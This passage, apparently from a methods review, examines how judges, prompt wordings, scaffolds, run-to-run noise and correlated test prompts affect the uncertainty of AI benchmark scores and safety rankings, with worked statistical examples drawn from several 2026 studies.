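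The scaffold effects are uncertain, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, and for Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). Only ten of that benchmark's 13 models ran in both of its scaffolds. The scaffolds are also not a random sample, since usually one is general-purpose and another is built for the benchmark.

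Hardy and colleagues could not measure run-to-run noise separately, because evaluators had rarely repeated a task with the same model and scaffold. Their logistic model fixes the residual variance at π²/3 instead of estimating it from the data. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether some models are noisier than others.

Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one is projected to raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because models' advantages on individual benchmarks partly average out. The resulting estimates of model ability had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for plain average scores. Each of those comparisons included only six to 20 models, and all four intervals for the improvement include zero. None of the nine leaderboard benchmarks is a safety benchmark.

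### Judges and prompt wordings

Messing (2026) examined the safety benchmark AILuminate in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three AI judges repeatedly rated 141 saved answers from four models, using different wordings of the judging prompt. MLCommons, the industry body that makes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.

Differences in the judges' general strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7%, and different reactions to the prompt wordings added 12.4%. Noise from repeating the same judgement added less than 0.5%, although its variance was much higher for sex crimes (0.033) than for specialised advice (0.001).

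These shares do not directly measure the uncertainty in a ranking. If the same judges rate every model, their general strictness cancels in the comparison, though it matters more when an evaluator checks a score against a pass mark. A ranking depends on whether different judges favour different models, and Messing notes that the decomposition does not include that interaction. The figure of less than 0.5% applies only to the judges, because they re-rated saved answers and the tested models did not answer again. The models' own run-to-run noise is mixed into the differences between answers.

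If an analyst uses only one judge and one prompt, the usual interval becomes less likely to contain the true value as the data grow. Let s²/n be the sampling variance with n comparisons, and let c² be the variance between possible choices of judge and prompt. The correct error variance is s²/n + c², but the usual interval includes only s²/n. As n grows, the interval shrinks around the answer that this one judge and prompt would give.

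Messing demonstrated this by resampling matches from Chatbot Arena, taking the average over three judges and five prompt wordings as the true score. The usual 95% interval contained that score reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. If the errors are normal, c² was about 1.6 times s²/n at 2,000 matches, and coverage would fall to about 49% with 10,000.

The measured effect of wording depends heavily on which wordings the researcher includes. On the MMLU knowledge test, four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth did not tell models to answer with a letter, so the token limit cut off many responses. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. If the analysis had included it and counted the cut-off responses as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

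Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the interaction between judges and tested systems. Up to nine AI judges rated answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability cannot exceed

signal variance / [signal variance + V(system × judge)].

The table shows this ceiling for three public sets of items, and how many judges an evaluator would need to reach a conventional threshold of 0.8 with 30 items.

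| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate reached through another provider, so the six current judges give a fairer test. Among those six, a single judge is enough for Arena-Hard, but no number of items would raise MT-Bench's reliability to 0.8. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete unless the analyst says which judges it covers.

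The form of the question mattered even more than the number of judges. In a smaller test with 11 systems, judges compared each system's answer with a fixed baseline answer instead of grading it alone. The ceiling rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and this advantage varied between systems, so the evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders. A safety evaluator could ask which of two replies is more harmful, which might give a more reliable ranking but would not show how often either model complies with harmful requests.

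Anand also found a fault that could spoil any measurement of run-to-run noise. The service that passed requests to the judges stored their replies and reused them, so at first 99.8% of the repeated ratings were exact copies. An analyst fitting a varying-variance model to those ratings would have estimated almost no noise and produced intervals that were too narrow.

### Prompts that resemble each other

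Adversarial tests often contain many versions of the same attack, so a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) group prompts by how similar their text is and give each group one success probability. Their Bayesian model estimates the number of groups along with the probabilities. They tested it on four kinds of attack from Garak, a security-testing tool, running two 2.8-billion-parameter models 25 times on each prompt.

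Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the groups are equal in size and prompts within a group behave identically, a factor of 5.6 makes intervals for the new-items question about 2.4 times too narrow.

Yet Llewellyn and colleagues' corrected intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones in every test. For attacks that use terminal control codes, the ordinary interval for the Mamba model's success rate runs from 22% to 40%, and one of the corrected intervals runs from 24% to 28%. Their statistical model accounts for uncertainty about each group's success probability, but not about which groups the test happens to contain. The narrow interval therefore does not show how Mamba would respond to new kinds of attack.

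The correction also changes what the average measures, because every group counts equally however many prompts it contains. On the same test, the plain success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for the other model, Pythia. With equal weight for each group, they were 26% and 24%. An evaluator might prefer the second comparison, but most of the change comes from the weights rather than from a better estimate of noise. The method predicted left-out prompts better, cutting the average error by 4% to 73%. Those prompts came from groups also used to fit the method, so this does not test predictions for new kinds of attack.

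An analyst can instead resample whole groups, as Qiu did with programming tasks, but this works poorly when there are few groups or the outcome is rare. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, intervals from 12 to 15 groups had 91% to 92% coverage, and intervals with a t multiplier had 93% to 95%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports coverage of only about 80% when the true rate was 3%. Safety evaluators often need to measure rates that low, for example when a model rarely complies with harmful requests.

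### What published intervals include

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, the published error bars include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs, although two models can still be distinguishable when their intervals overlap. Apart from any effect shared by all the models, each model's score varied between scaffolds with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. For two models tested in one scaffold, this variation alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 4.9 points, so a lead would have to exceed about 9.7 points to be clear.

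*DiscernBench* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to cooperate, refuse or refer a problem upwards, computes its intervals by resampling scenarios. Its appendix says the intervals leave out run-to-run variation because each configuration ran only once. This overstates the omission, because the spread between scenarios already includes ordinary run-to-run noise. The intervals miss only disturbances that affect all the scenarios together.

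*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on each software bug. It gives intervals for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of bugs, and separately reports how much results varied between attempts at the same bug. It also reports how the results change when it leaves out all the bugs from one software system, because bugs from the same system may be related.

Resampling items cannot show the effect of anything that stayed the same for every item, such as the judge. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, states that Beam refuses or "pivots" on 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate in a selected group of open-weight models. Another judge might distinguish pivots from partial compliance differently, and resampling the requests would not show whether Beam would still have the highest rate.

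*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes tests from records of real agent sessions. A model receives the record up to the point where the original agent misbehaved, then writes the next turn, which three AI judges grade. Nine frontier models each passed between 22.9% and 33.5% of the tests.

Treating all 4,125 tests as independent would give an error bar of about 1.4 points on either side of the average pass rate of 26.7%. But the tests belong to 107 benchmarks, each about one kind of misbehaviour, and pass rates varied greatly between kinds. Models passed 67.9% of the tests that required a correctly formed tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before going ahead. If any two results from the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.1, the error bar would be about 3 points. Part of this error would cancel when comparing models, because they all took the same tests.

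More tests would not remove two other possible biases. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, are also among the nine tested models, so any preference for their own style could affect the ranking. The tests start where the models in the original sessions went wrong, and those were mainly Doubao Seed 2.0 models. The tests may therefore be unusually hard for the later Doubao model among the nine. Min and colleagues found that the judges' pass/fail decisions agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with each other. That supports the grading in general but does not rule out a small bias towards particular models.

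### Whether unequal run-to-run noise still matters

If judges and scaffolds cause most of the uncertainty, work on unequal run-to-run noise may be misplaced. To see how strong this objection can be, suppose that the four models in the earlier example, two quiet and two noisy, all ran in one scaffold, and that each model's score varies between scaffolds by the 3.5 points that Messing found on Terminal-Bench. The table gives the probability that the leading model of each pair is really better, first in this scaffold and then across scaffolds.

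| Comparison | This scaffold, correct noise | This scaffold, one variance | Scaffolds in general, correct noise | Scaffolds in general, one variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B (both quiet) | 98% | 72% | 60% | 59% |
| B above C (quiet, noisy) | 93% | 93% | 71% | 71% |
| C above D (both noisy) | 92% | 97.5% | 76% | 77% |

When the question is which model is safest in any scaffold, choosing the wrong noise model changes the probabilities by about one percentage point. Ignoring the scaffold changes them by 16 to 38 points, even when the noise model is correct. An evaluator asking this question should therefore test more scaffolds before refining the noise estimates.

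Messing's results on how to spend a budget support the same conclusion. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%. On MMLU, running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on new questions and then on new wordings.

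The objection is weaker when the scaffold is part of what the evaluator wants to test. A company that will deploy one complete system does not need to know how the model would behave in another scaffold. When Hardy and colleagues rank systems, the only remaining error comes from tasks and runs. Run-to-run noise can be a substantial part of that error if there are few tasks. If an automatic test does the scoring, run-to-run noise is all of the error for the fixed-benchmark question.

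The earlier location-scale model can also include both kinds of variation if the analyst adds an effect for each model-scaffold pair and each model-judge pair to the equation for the expected score. The equation for the size of the noise stays the same. The analyst can then use repeated runs to estimate the noise equation and changes of scaffold or judge to estimate the new effects.

NIST recommends a related tool, the generalized linear mixed model, which separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For yes/no answers, it resembles the hierarchical binomial models described earlier. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It is useful for comparing tasks with similar average scores. The models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task,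 their answers to a given question were more consistent, but performance varied more between questions.

For generalized accuracy (accuracy on new items), the mixed model gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. That extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, so NIST advises evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

Evaluators need to disclose whether they treat the judges and scaffolds as samples from a wider group or as the only ones of interest. Hardy and colleagues treat scaffolds as a sample. Messing treats judges as deliberate choices but still widens the intervals to allow for new ones. If the evaluator cares only about the judges used, these nominal 95% intervals are too wide, because they contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

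The combined model also requires data from more than one scaffold, because with only one an analyst cannot separate an AI model's ability from how well it works with that scaffold. To limit the number of runs, evaluators can run every AI model with several judges or scaffolds and repeat only some of the combinations.

The noise model matters again once the other sources of variation have partly averaged out. If the evaluator in the four-model example spread each model's 25 passes evenly over five scaffolds, the correct probability that C is better than D across scaffolds would be 87%. The constant-variance model would give 91%, which understates the risk of ranking the two models wrongly by about a third.
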